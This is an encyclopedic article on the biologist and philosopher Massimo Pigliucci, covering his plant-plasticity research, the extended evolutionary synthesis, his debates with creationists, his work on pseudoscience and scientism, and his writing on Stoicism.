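# Massimo Pigliucci: career, ideas and public views

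## Training, academic posts and the move from biology to philosophy

Massimo Pigliucci (born 1964) is an Italian biologist and philosopher who holds the K.D. Irani chair in philosophy at the City College of New York. He studied how plants respond to their surroundings for about two decades, then made a second career in the philosophy of science. Much of his philosophical work concerns pseudoscience, meaning practices that are presented as science but don't meet its standards. General readers know him mostly for his books on how to live by Stoicism, a school of ancient Greek and Roman philosophy. He has also argued in public against creationism, against the idea that science can settle moral questions, and against the prospect of moving a human mind into a computer.

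### Degrees and posts

Pigliucci grew up in Rome and earned his first degree there, in biological sciences, from Sapienza University in 1986. He received a doctorate in genetics from the University of Ferrara in 1990. He then worked under the plant biologist Carl Schlichting at the University of Connecticut until 1994, according to the entry *Massimo Pigliucci, PhD* in Neurotree, an online family tree of academic supervisors and their students.

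Sources differ on the field of Pigliucci's Connecticut doctorate. He called it a PhD in botany in *Interview with an Evolutionary Biologist* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006), and the Nour Foundation's speaker profile, *Massimo Pigliucci*, does the same. His City College of New York faculty page, also titled *Massimo Pigliucci*, gives the field as evolutionary biology. The descriptions probably differ because he worked on plants in a department of ecology and evolutionary biology.

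Pigliucci then did postdoctoral research at Brown University, according to his profile on a research project's website, Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Massimo Pigliucci*. In the first half of 1995, Weeds World, an electronic newsletter for people who study the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*, carried an abstract with his Brown address. The Christmas issue listed him in the botany department of the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, so he probably started there during 1995. He became an associate professor and in 1999 won a university award for promise in research, according to Internet Infidels' *Massimo Pigliucci*. At Tennessee he also founded a Darwin Day and began to debate creationists.

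During his Tennessee years, Pigliucci received the Theodosius Dobzhansky Prize from the Society for the Study of Evolution. The award is usually dated 1997, though Neurotree lists 1996. According to the notice in Florida State University's *SSE*, the prize goes to an outstanding young evolutionary biologist for both past work and future promise.

In 2003, while still running a laboratory at Tennessee, Pigliucci earned a third doctorate there, in philosophy. He listed a Tennessee address that September when he spoke to Italian ecologists, in a talk published as *Natural selection and its limits* (2004). In 2004, students and postdoctoral researchers were joining him at Stony Brook University on Long Island. He was an associate professor there in both the ecology and evolution department and the philosophy department, according to his American Scientist author page, *Massimo Pigliucci*.

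Pigliucci gave up biology in 2009 and that September became professor of philosophy at Lehman College, a campus of the City University of New York in the Bronx. In April 2014, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced in *Pigliucci from Lehman to City College* that he had accepted the Irani professorship at City College and would keep his place at the university's Graduate Center.

He is also a fellow of the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, part of the scientific skepticism movement, and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association cited him for "fundamental studies of genotype by environmental interactions" and for publicly defending evolutionary biology against pseudoscience.

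### Phenotypic plasticity

The first half of that citation refers to phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of one genotype (a particular set of genes) to produce different traits in different environments. Biologists draw it as a reaction norm, a curve showing the trait value a genotype produces in each environment. For example, if a gardener grows copies of two plant genotypes in full sun and in shade, each genotype's reaction norm shows its trait value in both conditions.

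| Genotype | Height in sun | Height in shade | Average | Sun minus shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm | 35 cm | 27.5 cm | −15 cm |
| B | 30 cm | 25 cm | 27.5 cm | +5 cm |

If height is plotted against light, A's line rises from sun to shade, B's falls, and the two cross. B is taller in the sun and A is taller in the shade, so a gardener who used only the sunny bed would credit B with genes for tallness, and one who used only the shady bed would credit A. Both would be wrong, because the plants have the same average height and differ only in their plasticity, shown in the last column. Biologists call this pattern, where the effect of the environment depends on the genotype, a genotype-by-environment interaction. It makes it hard even to state the question of whether a trait comes from nature or nurture, and in 2025 Pigliucci and the philosopher Jonathan Kaplan published a chapter titled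 "Nature vs nurture: time to let it go".

In his doctoral work, Pigliucci looked for genetic differences in how plants respond to their environment. He studied *Arabidopsis*, which is small, grows quickly and is genetically well understood. In *Reaction Norms of Arabidopsis. I. Plasticity of Characters and Correlations*, Pigliucci, Whitton and Schlichting raised four populations at four levels each of water, light and nutrients and measured nine traits. The populations differed genetically in their responses to light and to nutrients, but not to water.

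A later experiment produced a real case of crossing lines. In *Comparative Studies of Evolutionary Responses to Light Environments in Arabidopsis*, Pigliucci, Pollard and Cruzan (2003) grew eight lines of the plant, two each from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, under two kinds of light. Leaves absorb red light and reflect far-red light, which lies at the edge of what the human eye can see, so a plant with neighbours receives relatively little red. One treatment had equal parts of red and far-red, as in open sun, and the other had twice as much far-red as red, as under foliage. In theory, a plant that detects neighbours should flower early, branch less and grow tall, so that it reaches the light before they shade it.

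As predicted, the plants generally made fewer leaves and flowered sooner in simulated shade. The light treatment had no detectable effect on average stem length across the eight lines, but that average hid strong differences between them. One Danish line grew much taller in the shade, as predicted, and one Norwegian line grew much shorter. The other six hardly reacted. Some stayed under 10 cm and the rest reached 40 to 60 cm whatever the light.

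The same two lines also seemed to trade places in the number of fruits on the main stem, a rough measure of reproductive success. The Danish line ranked last in sun and first in shade, and the Norwegian line did the reverse. This would be the more important result, because it would mean that each line does best in its own kind of light, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Pigliucci and colleagues treated it only as a hint. They drew a firmer conclusion from the finding that lines with similar chloroplast DNA did not have similar reaction norms, which suggests that plasticity in this species evolves quickly and is not just inherited from a shared ancestor. The study was limited because each population supplied a single genotype and the lamps burned for 22 hours a day, longer than any summer day where the seeds came from.

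None of this shows that plasticity benefits the plant. To show that, a biologist has to count offspring in the field, and Pigliucci described such a study by his laboratory. With Carolyn Wells he studied *Proserpinaca*, a genus of pond-edge plants that spend part of the year under water. One species grows finely divided leaves below the surface, where gases diffuse slowly, and ordinary leaves above it. Over two seasons, the individuals with the greatest contrast between the two kinds of leaf grew fastest and made the most flowers and fruits. A close relative in the same ponds never changes its leaves. It seems to cope through its roots instead, where many of the cell walls collapse and probably let gas through.

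Pigliucci's largest field experiment began in 2005, when he was at Stony Brook, and was published in 2024 as *Rapid phenotypic differentiation in the iconic Japanese knotweed s.l. invading novel habitats* (Yuan, Pigliucci and Richards). Japanese knotweed is among the world's worst invasive plants. On Long Island it grows on beaches, beside salt marshes and along roads, yet it has very little genetic variety because it spreads largely from pieces of underground stem. The experiment examined how a plant with so few genotypes copes with such different habitats.

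The team dug up stems at twelve sites, four in each of three habitats, and cut them into genetically identical pieces. They planted copies of each in its home site and in one site in each of the other two habitats. They planted 1,287 in all and harvested the survivors in September 2006. If the plants had adapted to their own habitats, local plants should have outperformed those from other habitats.

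Plants sometimes did better in their native habitat. Marsh plants put on more weight in the marsh than beach plants, and probably more than roadside plants, but they did not survive better there. Roadside plants survived best by the road, where the three groups looked alike. On the beach, the natives were a third of the height of the roadside plants and weighed less than either group of newcomers. Local adaptation predicts the opposite, though the natives did outlive the roadside plants. Yuan and colleagues call the evidence for local adaptation mixed, and that seems right. Only about three plants in ten lived to the harvest, and a storm washed away one beach garden. The individual garden accounted for 14 to 43 per cent of the variation in the measured traits, against 2 to 8 per cent for the types of habitat that the study set out to compare. That is a sign of plasticity, and also of how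 noisy field experiments are.

### The extended evolutionary synthesis

Pigliucci went on from results like these to make a claim about evolutionary theory as a whole. The standard theory, called the modern synthesis, took shape between the 1920s and 1940s, when biologists combined Darwin's natural selection with Mendel's genetics. It describes evolution chiefly as change in how common different gene variants are in a population. In 2007 Pigliucci asked in the journal *Evolution* whether biology needs an extended evolutionary synthesis, a larger theory that would also include topics such as plasticity, development and non-genetic inheritance.

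His argument starts from a remark by the philosopher Karl Popper. Darwin wanted to explain the forms of living things, and the modern synthesis turned his theory into a theory of genes. Development, the process by which an egg or a seed becomes a body, connects genes to forms, but the modern synthesis explained little about it. Pigliucci proposed adding concepts to the theory to fill this gap. They included plasticity; epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on changes in gene activity without changes in the DNA sequence; and evolvability, a lineage's capacity to generate variation that selection can use. In 2010 he and the biologist Gerd Müller edited *Evolution: The Extended Synthesis*, which collected arguments for this extension from several fields.

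Pigliucci used the word "grafting" to suggest a modest change. He has described the move from the modern to the extended synthesis as a step within one Darwinian tradition, not a change of paradigm. An obvious objection is that if the old theory can absorb the new topics, it may already have done so.

Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues gave that reply in *Nature* in 2014, in a paired debate with Kevin Laland, Müller and other supporters of the extension. Pigliucci signed neither side's piece. Wray and Hoekstra's group agreed that plasticity and the other phenomena are real and worth study. But they said evolutionary biologists have long studied them with existing tools, and that some of the interest goes back to Darwin, who wrote a book on how earthworms alter the soil they live in. They argued that a topic should get a bigger place in the theory when the evidence shows that it matters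 more than people thought, and that renaming the theory adds nothing.

The disagreement looks verbal but includes a factual question about the order of events. In the conventional account, plasticity is a trait like any other, in that genotypes differ in it and selection favours some of them. Many supporters of the extension think that plasticity can also come first. On this view, a new environment causes existing genotypes to produce a new form, the form proves useful, and genetic change then makes it permanent. Pigliucci was aware of this possibility by the mid-1990s, when he and Schlichting, in *Reaction Norms of Arabidopsis. IV. Relationships between plasticity and fitness*, named the generation of novel forms as one of the roles that biologists had proposed for plasticity in evolution.

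His own experiments, however, mostly support the conventional account. The greenhouse study with Schlichting found selection acting on the plasticity of branching and growth rate. The Scandinavian lines differed genetically in their reaction norms. The pond plants with the most plastic leaves produced the most flowers and fruits. A defender of the modern synthesis can accept all these findings without revising the theory, because they show that plasticity evolves but not that it leads evolutionary change.

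Knotweed could support the other side, because a plant that adapts quickly with hardly any genetic variety might be relying on non-genetic inheritance. But Yuan and colleagues could not say whether the differences they found were genetic or epigenetic, and they left the question to further work. In 2025 *General-purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion* compared 55 populations from Japan and China with 73 from Europe and North America, all grown in two gardens in China. It attributed the invaders' success partly to genotypes that do well in many settings and partly to greater plasticity in how they spread by cloning, and here again the plasticity had evolved.

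The critics make the better case that existing theory has room for plasticity. The stronger claim, that plastic changes often come before genetic ones, still depends on evidence from particular cases. Supporters continue to argue for it, and in 2024 Laland, who now publishes as Kevin Lala, and four co-authors set out the developmental view in the book *Evolution Evolving*. Pigliucci has largely stopped taking part in the dispute. His page at the City College of New York lists his research interests as the philosophy of science, pseudoscience and practical philosophies such as Stoicism.

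### Why he left biology

The turn to philosophy began well before he changed jobs. For his third doctorate Pigliucci (2003), in *Dangerous Habits*, took as his premise a line from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: "There is no such thing as philosophy-free science". Scientists who think they do without philosophy have merely failed to inspect the assumptions and metaphors they work with. Pigliucci wanted to inspect some of them. A whole science was too much for one project, so he chose eight case studies from evolutionary biology and sorted them under three headings: unexamined baggage, bad habits, and good and bad metaphors. Kaplan supervised the thesis, and the ecologist Daniel Simberloff was among the other advisers. Pigliucci hoped that someone trained on both sides could write philosophy of use to working biologists. He liked the Dennett line enough to use it again at the head of his first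 column for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, *What is Philosophy of Science Good For?*

While at Stony Brook, Pigliucci questioned the use of the G matrix, a standard tool of evolutionary biology that he had used himself. This table records how much genetic variation a population has for each trait and how far pairs of traits vary together. Biologists usually infer that selection will have difficulty changing two tightly linked traits independently. Pigliucci and Mark Camara had tried to breed *Arabidopsis* against the link between the number of leaves and the date of flowering. The plants responded at first but then reverted, even in populations to which the experimenters had added new mutations. Yet Pigliucci argued in *Genetic variance–covariance matrices*, first submitted in January 2004, that studies of G cannot reveal constraints on natural selection, for conceptual as well as empirical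 reasons.

Pigliucci has publicly given two quite different explanations for leaving biology altogether. In 2009, a few months into the Lehman job, he said in *Crossing The Divide* that he could do more good by teaching philosophy. He described introductory biology as making students memorise the equivalent of a phone directory and repeat it in the exam, and added that many studies had found that ordinary science teaching does nothing for people's understanding of science. Philosophy, he argued, examines ideas and how well they stand up to scrutiny, so teaching it amounts to one long course in critical thinking, which citizens need to avoid being manipulated by politicians and the media. The first class he chose to teach at Lehman was Critical Reasoning. He reported that his students in the Bronx, many of them children of immigrants and hoping for careers in medicine, law or business, were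 excited by logical fallacies.

Seven years later, in the *APA Member Interview* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pigliucci attributed the change to a midlife crisis and did not mention students as a reason. He had enjoyed biology for over two decades but wanted new challenges, and he had loved philosophy since studying it at school in Italy. He was also glad to be free of large grant proposals, which had become "a major drag".

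The two accounts are compatible, since Pigliucci could have been tired of grant proposals and also have believed that philosophy does more for the young. But the 2009 argument is weaker than it looks. He cited research on the failure of science teaching but none on the success of philosophy teaching, and he compared a crowded biology lecture with a philosophy class that was going well. A biologist could answer that bad biology courses should be replaced with better ones. The 2016 account fits the dates more easily. Pigliucci earned a philosophy doctorate in 2003, soon held a joint appointment, and gave up biology six years after the doctorate, so he had been leaving for some time. His remark in 2009 that he had been a biologist until the previous semester makes the change sound more sudden than it was.

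Nor was it complete. When the knotweed paper finally appeared in 2024, Pigliucci's address on it was the philosophy department at City College.

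## Pseudoscience, scientism and the work of a public skeptic

### Debates with creationists

Pigliucci did not know that people disputed evolution until after he moved to the United States in 1990. Soon after he joined the University of Tennessee, state legislators considered a bill that would have forbidden teachers to present evolution as fact. The bill failed, but it prompted him and some colleagues to hold their first Darwin Day in 1997. He also debated creationists, who believe that God made living things much as the Bible describes.

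Pigliucci met Duane Gish, of the Institute for Creation Research in California, at least five times. *140 years after Darwin, creationists are still fighting evolution*, by the journalist Jesse Fox Mayshark, describes a 1998 debate in Knoxville before an audience largely from local churches. Gish said that no fossils supported evolution, and Pigliucci answered that plenty did. Gish also said that evolution breaks the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases in a closed system. Pigliucci said that it does not (the Earth receives energy from the sun, so it is not a closed system). Nobody appeared to change sides, and one fourteen-year-old had come mainly to improve his own arguments against evolution.

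Some of Pigliucci's colleagues thought that such events gave creationists a platform. He replied that creationists already had the public's attention and that biologists needed the platform. He also worried about research funding, because officials who presented biology grants to Congress often replaced the word "evolution" with a euphemism.

The fifth debate with Gish drew about 1,200 people to a church in Winchester, Virginia, in December 2000. A creationist account, Banner of Truth's *Over a Thousand Attend Evolution Debate* (2001), complains that Pigliucci threatened to cancel unless both sides cut their hour-long opening speeches. He had good reason to want shorter speeches, because Gish was known for raising more objections than anyone could answer in the time, a technique that the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named the "Gish gallop". A one-sentence claim, such as that trilobites have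 no known ancestors, takes several minutes to answer. According to the same account, Pigliucci also told the audience that the debate was not scientific and would only confuse people. In 1998 he had called the dispute educational rather than scientific, but if the debates confused people, they were failing as education too.

He also debated Kent Hovind, who, like Gish, believed in a young Earth. The Obligate Scientist's *Darwin Days @ Cornell* (2009) includes a reader's link to a recording. Two other opponents, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the biologist Jonathan Wells, defended intelligent design, the view that some features of life point to a designer. Their position was harder to refute with evidence because it does not commit them to an age for the Earth or to any particular designer.

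In *Denying Evolution* (2002), Pigliucci blamed both sides for the controversy. He accused creationists of anti-intellectualism, and scientists of neglecting education and of scientism, a critical term for the view that science can answer every meaningful question, including moral ones. He had told Mayshark much the same four years earlier, saying that the public was ignorant, academics were apathetic, and many people preferred an answer that "requires no homework". In Mayshark's article, the historian Ronald Numbers offered another explanation, that the issue lies very close to people's sense of who they are. The boy in Knoxville fits Numbers's explanation better, because he had done his homework for the creationist side.

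### From Popper to Laudan

Anyone who wants to keep creationism out of science classes has to say what makes something a science. Philosophers call this the demarcation problem, and the best-known answer is Karl Popper's. In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper thought that a theory that could explain any case had passed no test. That year, astronomers also photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to check Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light by a particular amount. The photographs could have shown that Einstein was wrong. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would falsify it.

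The test misclassifies both astrology and string theory. Astrologers make claims that researchers can check and have found false, so astrology passes. String theory, the proposal that particles are tiny vibrating strings, makes no prediction that physicists can yet check, so it fails.

The physicist Pierre Duhem raised a further difficulty when he pointed out that scientists never test a theory in isolation. Pigliucci illustrates this with two planets in his 2023 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's theory. Astronomers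 could not have used Popper's rule to tell in advance which attempt to save Newton's theory was reasonable.

The philosopher Larry Laudan wanted to abandon the problem altogether. His reason was partly a court case. In 1982 a federal judge in Arkansas had to decide whether creationism was a science, and the philosopher Michael Ruse testified that it was not, partly because nobody could falsify its claims. Laudan objected that Ruse must have known how many philosophers had rejected or doubted that criterion. In 1983 he published "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem", whose main argument runs roughly as follows:

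1. A good criterion gives conditions that every science meets and nothing else does.
2. Philosophers have proposed criteria since Aristotle, and every one of them fails.
3. The sciences differ so much from each other that a better criterion is unlikely to turn up.
4. Philosophers should therefore drop the question, and with it the word "pseudoscience", and ask only how well the evidence supports a given claim.

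Many philosophers accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* calls Laudan's paper a "death certificate" and counts Pigliucci among those who later revived the subject. In 2013 he and the philosopher Maarten Boudry edited *Philosophy of Pseudoscience*, a collection of replies and new proposals, which they announced on Pigliucci's blog.

### Science as a cluster concept

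In *The Demarcation Problem*, his chapter in that book, Pigliucci accepts the second step of Laudan's argument but rejects the first. Few interesting concepts have the kind of strict conditions Laudan demanded. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Many games have a winner, but solitaire need not, and no list of features covers all games and nothing else. People still learn the word from examples and use it without trouble. Philosophers call this a family resemblance or cluster concept. Pigliucci had already treated biological species this way, since a definition based on interbreeding suits mammals but not bacteria.

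Pigliucci proposed grading fields on at least two scales, empirical support and theoretical depth. Theoretical depth includes whether a field's ideas are coherent and fit with the rest of knowledge.

| Field | Empirical support | Theoretical depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | High | High | Established science |
| String theory | No new evidence so far | High | Proto- or quasi-science |
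| Astrology | Very low; it failed the controlled tests | Very low; it is incoherent and conflicts with physics and astronomy | Pseudoscience |

Much of social science has plenty of evidence but incomplete theory. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence has no positive evidence and only sketchy theory, yet Pigliucci puts it in the doubtful area between science and pseudoscience, well away from astrology.

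A graded concept can still exclude things at the extremes, just as a doctor who cannot say exactly when a raised temperature becomes a fever can still recognise one at 40 degrees. The philosopher Angelo Fasce objects that such a concept does not help an agency decide which research to fund, and that two people could apply the same graded criterion and reach opposite verdicts. Pigliucci grants both points. He answers that the agency will have no trouble with physics or homeopathy, and that for something like parapsychology it has to use its judgment and risk a mistake.

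This is a fair answer, but it gives up some of what he first hoped for. In the 2013 chapter he suggested making the scales rigorous with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. That would require numerical measures of support and depth, which he thought could certainly be developed. In the encyclopedia article, he rejects another philosopher's numerical cut-off because it is "hard to imagine" how anyone would obtain such figures. Without the figures, the two scales organise judgments that people have already made. Pigliucci requires this, since he thinks a good criterion should reproduce most of the sorting that scientists already accept. Hansson (2025), in *Science and Pseudo-Science*, likewise finds much more agreement about particular cases than about general criteria, but an astrologer who disputes the sorting has no reason to accept the scales.

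A larger problem is that low scores do not distinguish pseudoscience from honest failure. Pigliucci's example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature. He regards it as a legitimate scientific claim that turned out to be false and became a pseudoscience when a few people refused to give it up. The evidence was equally poor before and after that change, but the defenders behaved differently, and neither scale measures their behavior. He likewise argues that young-earth creationism is a pseudoscience because of how its defenders behave. Geologists can easily test the claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old, and it is false, but defenders respond by, for example, supposing without evidence that the laws of physics have changed.

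Pigliucci said in 2013 that the two scales were only a start, and his encyclopedia article discusses at length philosophers who consider how supporters of pseudoscience behave. Sven Ove Hansson counts a statement as pseudoscientific only if it is badly unreliable and belongs to a doctrine whose leading supporters present it as the best knowledge available. Victor Moberger argues that pseudoscientists share a culpable lack of concern for whether what they say is true. Hansson's condition is easier to apply, because anyone can check how a doctrine is presented, while a lack of concern is hard to prove. Franz Mesmer, who claimed in the eighteenth century to heal people with an invisible force, apparently believed he was doing good science.

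So Laudan was right that no short definition of pseudoscience will do, but he was wrong to conclude that the word is empty. Unlike "false", it means that a claim's supporters are borrowing the authority of science and won't accept its corrections.

### *Nonsense on Stilts* and its critics

Pigliucci had put the case to general readers in *Nonsense on Stilts* (2010, second edition 2018). The book covers doubtful cases such as string theory and evolutionary psychology, then astrology, UFOs, climate denial, the press and think tanks, and ends with advice on choosing which experts to trust. Reviewers disagreed sharply. The publisher's page quotes a *New Scientist* reviewer who called the book brilliant and wanted everyone to read it.

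Carlin Romano (2010) called it smug in *Science Warriors' Ego Trips*, an article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. He contrasted Pigliucci with Paul Kurtz, the philosopher who founded the committee behind the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*. Kurtz's rule, as Romano put it, was to investigate and explain, not to mock. Pigliucci had called Paul Feyerabend's philosophy of science "lunacy" and the sociologist Bruno Latour "a fool". He had also compared complaining that a biology textbook neglected creationism to demanding that astronomers consider the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

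Romano also challenged Pigliucci's claim that intelligent design is not a scientific theory because no observation could contradict it. Elsewhere in the book, Pigliucci rejects falsifiability as the sole test of science because scientists also confirm theories. Romano pointed out that an observation could in principle confirm intelligent design, for instance if aliens landed and proved that they had planted life on Earth. He thought this very unlikely, but not irrational to consider.

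The argument works against the sentence that Romano quoted but does not vindicate intelligent design. The theory fails on both of the scales that Pigliucci published three years later because it has no evidence and hardly any content, and the mere possibility of alien visitors supplies neither. Pigliucci later came close to agreeing with Romano about tone. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he criticises skeptics who dismiss strange claims without investigating them, and advises readers to ask whether they have interpreted an opponent charitably.

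The sociologist Barry Barnes (2010), who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asked why anyone who finds it so hard to say what science is should be trusted to say what is bunk. The fever example answers that. Barnes's other objection is harder to answer. Pigliucci tells readers to judge an expert by consulting other experts, checking qualifications and looking for peer-reviewed papers, but these checks all rely on the authority the reader is trying to assess. Barnes conceded that the advice may still be good, and someone without a laboratory may have nothing better. But a reader who follows it is trusting institutions, and Pigliucci's talk of checking facts makes the process sound more independent than it is.

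### Scientism and the New Atheists

Pseudoscientists call their work science when it isn't, and Pigliucci thinks some admirers of science also apply the word too broadly. His main targets were the New Atheists, a group of authors who published best-selling attacks on religion from 2004 onwards. Pigliucci is an atheist himself and found little new in their arguments. In *New Atheism and the Scientistic Turn in the Atheism Movement* (2013), he argued that they differed from earlier atheists by relying on science rather than philosophy. He largely spared Daniel Dennett and focused on the biologist Richard Dawkins, the physicist Victor Stenger and the writer Sam Harris, who trained in neuroscience.

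Dawkins and Stenger treated the existence of God as a scientific hypothesis and argued that the evidence refutes it. Pigliucci replied that the idea is too vague to be a hypothesis, because a believer can adjust it to fit any result. Someone could say, for example, that God made the universe last Thursday, complete with fossils and memories. This claim is absurd, but no experiment can refute it, and the reasons for rejecting it are philosophical.

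Harris had claimed in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values. Pigliucci agreed that facts matter to moral questions but denied that they settle them. Both men condemn the genital mutilation of girls, but Pigliucci argued that a brain scan measuring the girl's pain would add nothing to the reasons for condemning it. Harris also reported that brains show similar activity when people consider mathematical and ethical beliefs, and took this as a challenge to the distinction between facts and values. Pigliucci thought this an obvious mistake, because two beliefs can feel alike to the person who holds them, or look alike on a scan, and still need quite different kinds of support.

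Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist whom the paper mentions briefly, answered within weeks in *Pigliucci to all New Atheists* (2014), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that believers constantly offer evidence for God, from miracles to the physical constants of the universe, so they are treating God as a hypothesis whether or not Pigliucci thinks they should. Scientists have also tested supernatural claims, for instance by studying whether prayer heals the sick. Coyne also defended a broad use of the word "science". In his view, a plumber who forms and tests hypotheses to find a leak differs from a scientist only in the trappings.

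In *On Coyne, Harris, and PZ (with thanks to Dennett)*, Pigliucci (2014) replied that the prayer studies were badly conceived because a God who knew about the experiment would not have to cooperate. He added that if one had succeeded, atheists like himself and Coyne would have looked for a natural explanation.

Coyne is right that scientists can test specific claims, such as that prayer heals or that the Earth is young, and Pigliucci agrees about the young Earth. Pigliucci is right that believers can retreat to an untestable God, and that explaining what is wrong with this retreat takes philosophy. Their disagreement over what counts as "science" is largely verbal. Pigliucci proposed the Latin word *scientia* for science, philosophy, mathematics and logic together, and Coyne said he wouldn't mind if people classed science as a part of philosophy.

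The dispute with Harris is substantive, and Pigliucci has the better case. Harris assumes that morality is about the well-being of conscious creatures, and defends this by comparing it to medicine's assumption that health is worth having. But doctors did not discover by experiment that health is worth having. Scientists can help people reach a goal they have agreed on, but choosing the goal requires a different kind of argument.

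Others complained about Pigliucci's choice of targets. Stenger (2014), in *A Defense of New Atheism*, protested that he and the other targets had written popular books, not philosophical treatises. On Freethought Blogs, the biologist PZ Myers said the paper gave few examples of scientism and omitted the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he considered the most damning example.

In discussing religion, Pigliucci distinguishes between method and metaphysics. Scientists look only for natural causes, as a rule of method. The claim that nothing supernatural exists goes further, and he accepts it as a philosopher. On this view, a scientist can follow the rule at work and still believe in God. In August 2010 Coyne called such scientists philosophically inconsistent if they accept untested supernatural claims that they would never accept at work, and Pigliucci called him philosophically naive, as Coyne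 recounted in Why Evolution Is True's *Dr. Dr. Dr. Pigliucci replies* (2010).

Yet Pigliucci had once sounded much like Coyne. He told Mayshark in 1998 that intellectual honesty requires people to admit a broad conflict between science and religion, and that belief in any miracle denies what science is about. The later distinction usefully explains how a devout biologist can do excellent biology, but it doesn't answer Coyne's question, which was whether the biologist's beliefs are consistent. Some on the other side also had philosophical training. The philosopher Russell Blackford, who also argues that science undermines religion, wrote in *On Accommodationism* in The Philosophers' Magazine that Pigliucci seems to lose all objectivity on these subjects.

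### Columns, blogs and podcasts

Pigliucci made much of this argument in his own publications. He started Rationally Speaking as a monthly internet column in August 2000 and turned it into a blog in August 2005. Its stated model was the Marquis de Condorcet, an Enlightenment philosopher who thought intellectuals should hunt down prejudice wherever priests, schools and governments protected it. The blog published philosophy, politics, attacks on pseudoscience and his criticism of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. When he closed it in March 2014, it had 1,208 earlier posts and nearly 3.9 million views, according to the farewell post quoted in The Real Truth Project's *Nonsense on Stilts* (2014).

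In February 2010 he and the writer Julia Galef started a podcast of the same name about science and reasoning, often with guests. The first episode was about whether history can be a science. Pigliucci left in 2015, and Galef continued alone until 2021. He also wrote a column on science for *Skeptical Inquirer* from 2002 to 2015, and returned to the magazine in 2022 with a column on the philosophy of science. Its first article was *Science Denialism Is a Form of Pseudoscience*.

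After the blog closed in 2014, he edited Scientia Salon, an online magazine where academics and others wrote for general readers. He ended it in 2015 and went back to writing his own blog, first called Plato's Footnote and later Footnotes to Plato. Since 2022 his main outlet has been Figs in Winter, a newsletter mostly about ancient philosophy as a guide to life. He took the name from the Stoic teacher Epictetus, who said that only a fool looks for figs in winter.

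## Stoicism and the later turn to ancient Skepticism

### From secular humanism to Epictetus

Pigliucci grew up Catholic and left the faith as a teenager, according to psychotherapist Donald Robertson's 2020 review, *How to be a Stoic by Massimo Pigliucci*. For most of his adult life he called himself a secular humanist, by which he meant a politically progressive atheist. He also tried Buddhism but found its language and concepts alien.

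He then took up virtue ethics, the ancient approach that starts from what kind of person to be rather than from rules or results. His first guide was Aristotle, who thought that a good life requires good character but also things that depend partly on luck, such as health, friends and enough money. The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE, thought character was enough. They held that virtue is the only good and divided it into practical wisdom, courage, justice and temperance. They called health and wealth "indifferents", meaning that it is reasonable to prefer them but they don't make anyone a better person.

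Pigliucci had met Stoicism at school in Italy, so he must have been rediscovering it when, as UConn Magazine's *Stressed?* (2019) says, he discovered it on Twitter. He knew the Roman Stoics Seneca and Marcus Aurelius fairly well but did not read Epictetus until the autumn of 2014, as he recounts in *A Field Guide to a Happy Life* (2020). Epictetus was a slave who gained his freedom, taught philosophy in Rome until the emperor Domitian banished him, and then ran a famous school in Greece. The passage that caught Pigliucci's attention was Epictetus's joke that if he had to die now, he would die now, but if later, he would have his lunch first.

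On 2 February 2015, *The New York Times* published Pigliucci's essay "How to Be a Stoic". He had pitched it to Simon Critchley, who ran the paper's philosophy series, soon after the series carried a piece critical of Stoicism. In Ryan Holiday's *An Interview on Stoicism with Massimo Pigliucci*, he said that an editor told him the day after publication that it was the most emailed article on the site and the seventh most read. That summer he closed Scientia Salon to work on a book and a blog about Stoicism. Conservative Tendency's blog post *Massimo the Stoic* (2015) expressed strong reservations about reviving a tradition that grew up in such different cultures. The book, *How to Be a Stoic*, came out in 2017 and became a bestseller.

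### The dichotomy of control

Epictetus's handbook, the *Enchiridion*, opens by distinguishing what is up to us (our opinions, motives, desires and aversions) from what is not (our bodies, property and reputations). This distinction is known as the dichotomy of control, but Pigliucci explained in a talk published as *Updating Epictetus And Stoicism For the 21st century* that he prefers the words "up to us" because "control" invites misunderstanding.

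The Roman statesman Cicero illustrated the idea with an archer. An archer can practise, aim carefully and decide when to let go, but then a gust may carry the arrow off or the target may move. Hitting the target therefore depends partly on chance, while an archer whose goal is to shoot as well as possible has already succeeded or failed when the arrow leaves the bow. The archer still aims for a hit and prefers one, but has no reason to be upset if a good shot misses. Pigliucci concludes that people should set goals about their efforts, not about outcomes.

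The philosopher William Irvine objected that two categories are too few and added a third, for things partly in our control. A tennis player, for example, does not control the result of a match but can influence it by practicing. A blogger, The Mad Stoic (2017), replied that practice improves the player and not the outcome, which seems implausible because better players are more likely to win. Pigliucci's better answer is that anything we merely influence breaks down into parts that are up to us and parts that are not. His example in 2020 was catching the coronavirus. Washing his hands and wearing a mask were up to him, while the biology of the virus and other people's behavior were not.

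The answer works, but it leaves less up to us than the mask example suggests. Epictetus put the body among the things that are not up to us, and someone whose hands are tied cannot put on a mask, so even wearing one takes working hands as well as a decision. If we set aside everything that depends on the body or the outside world, only judgments and decisions remain, and a critic can still ask whether those are wholly up to a person who is exhausted or depressed. This makes little difference in practice, since Irvine also advises the tennis player to aim at playing well rather than at winning.

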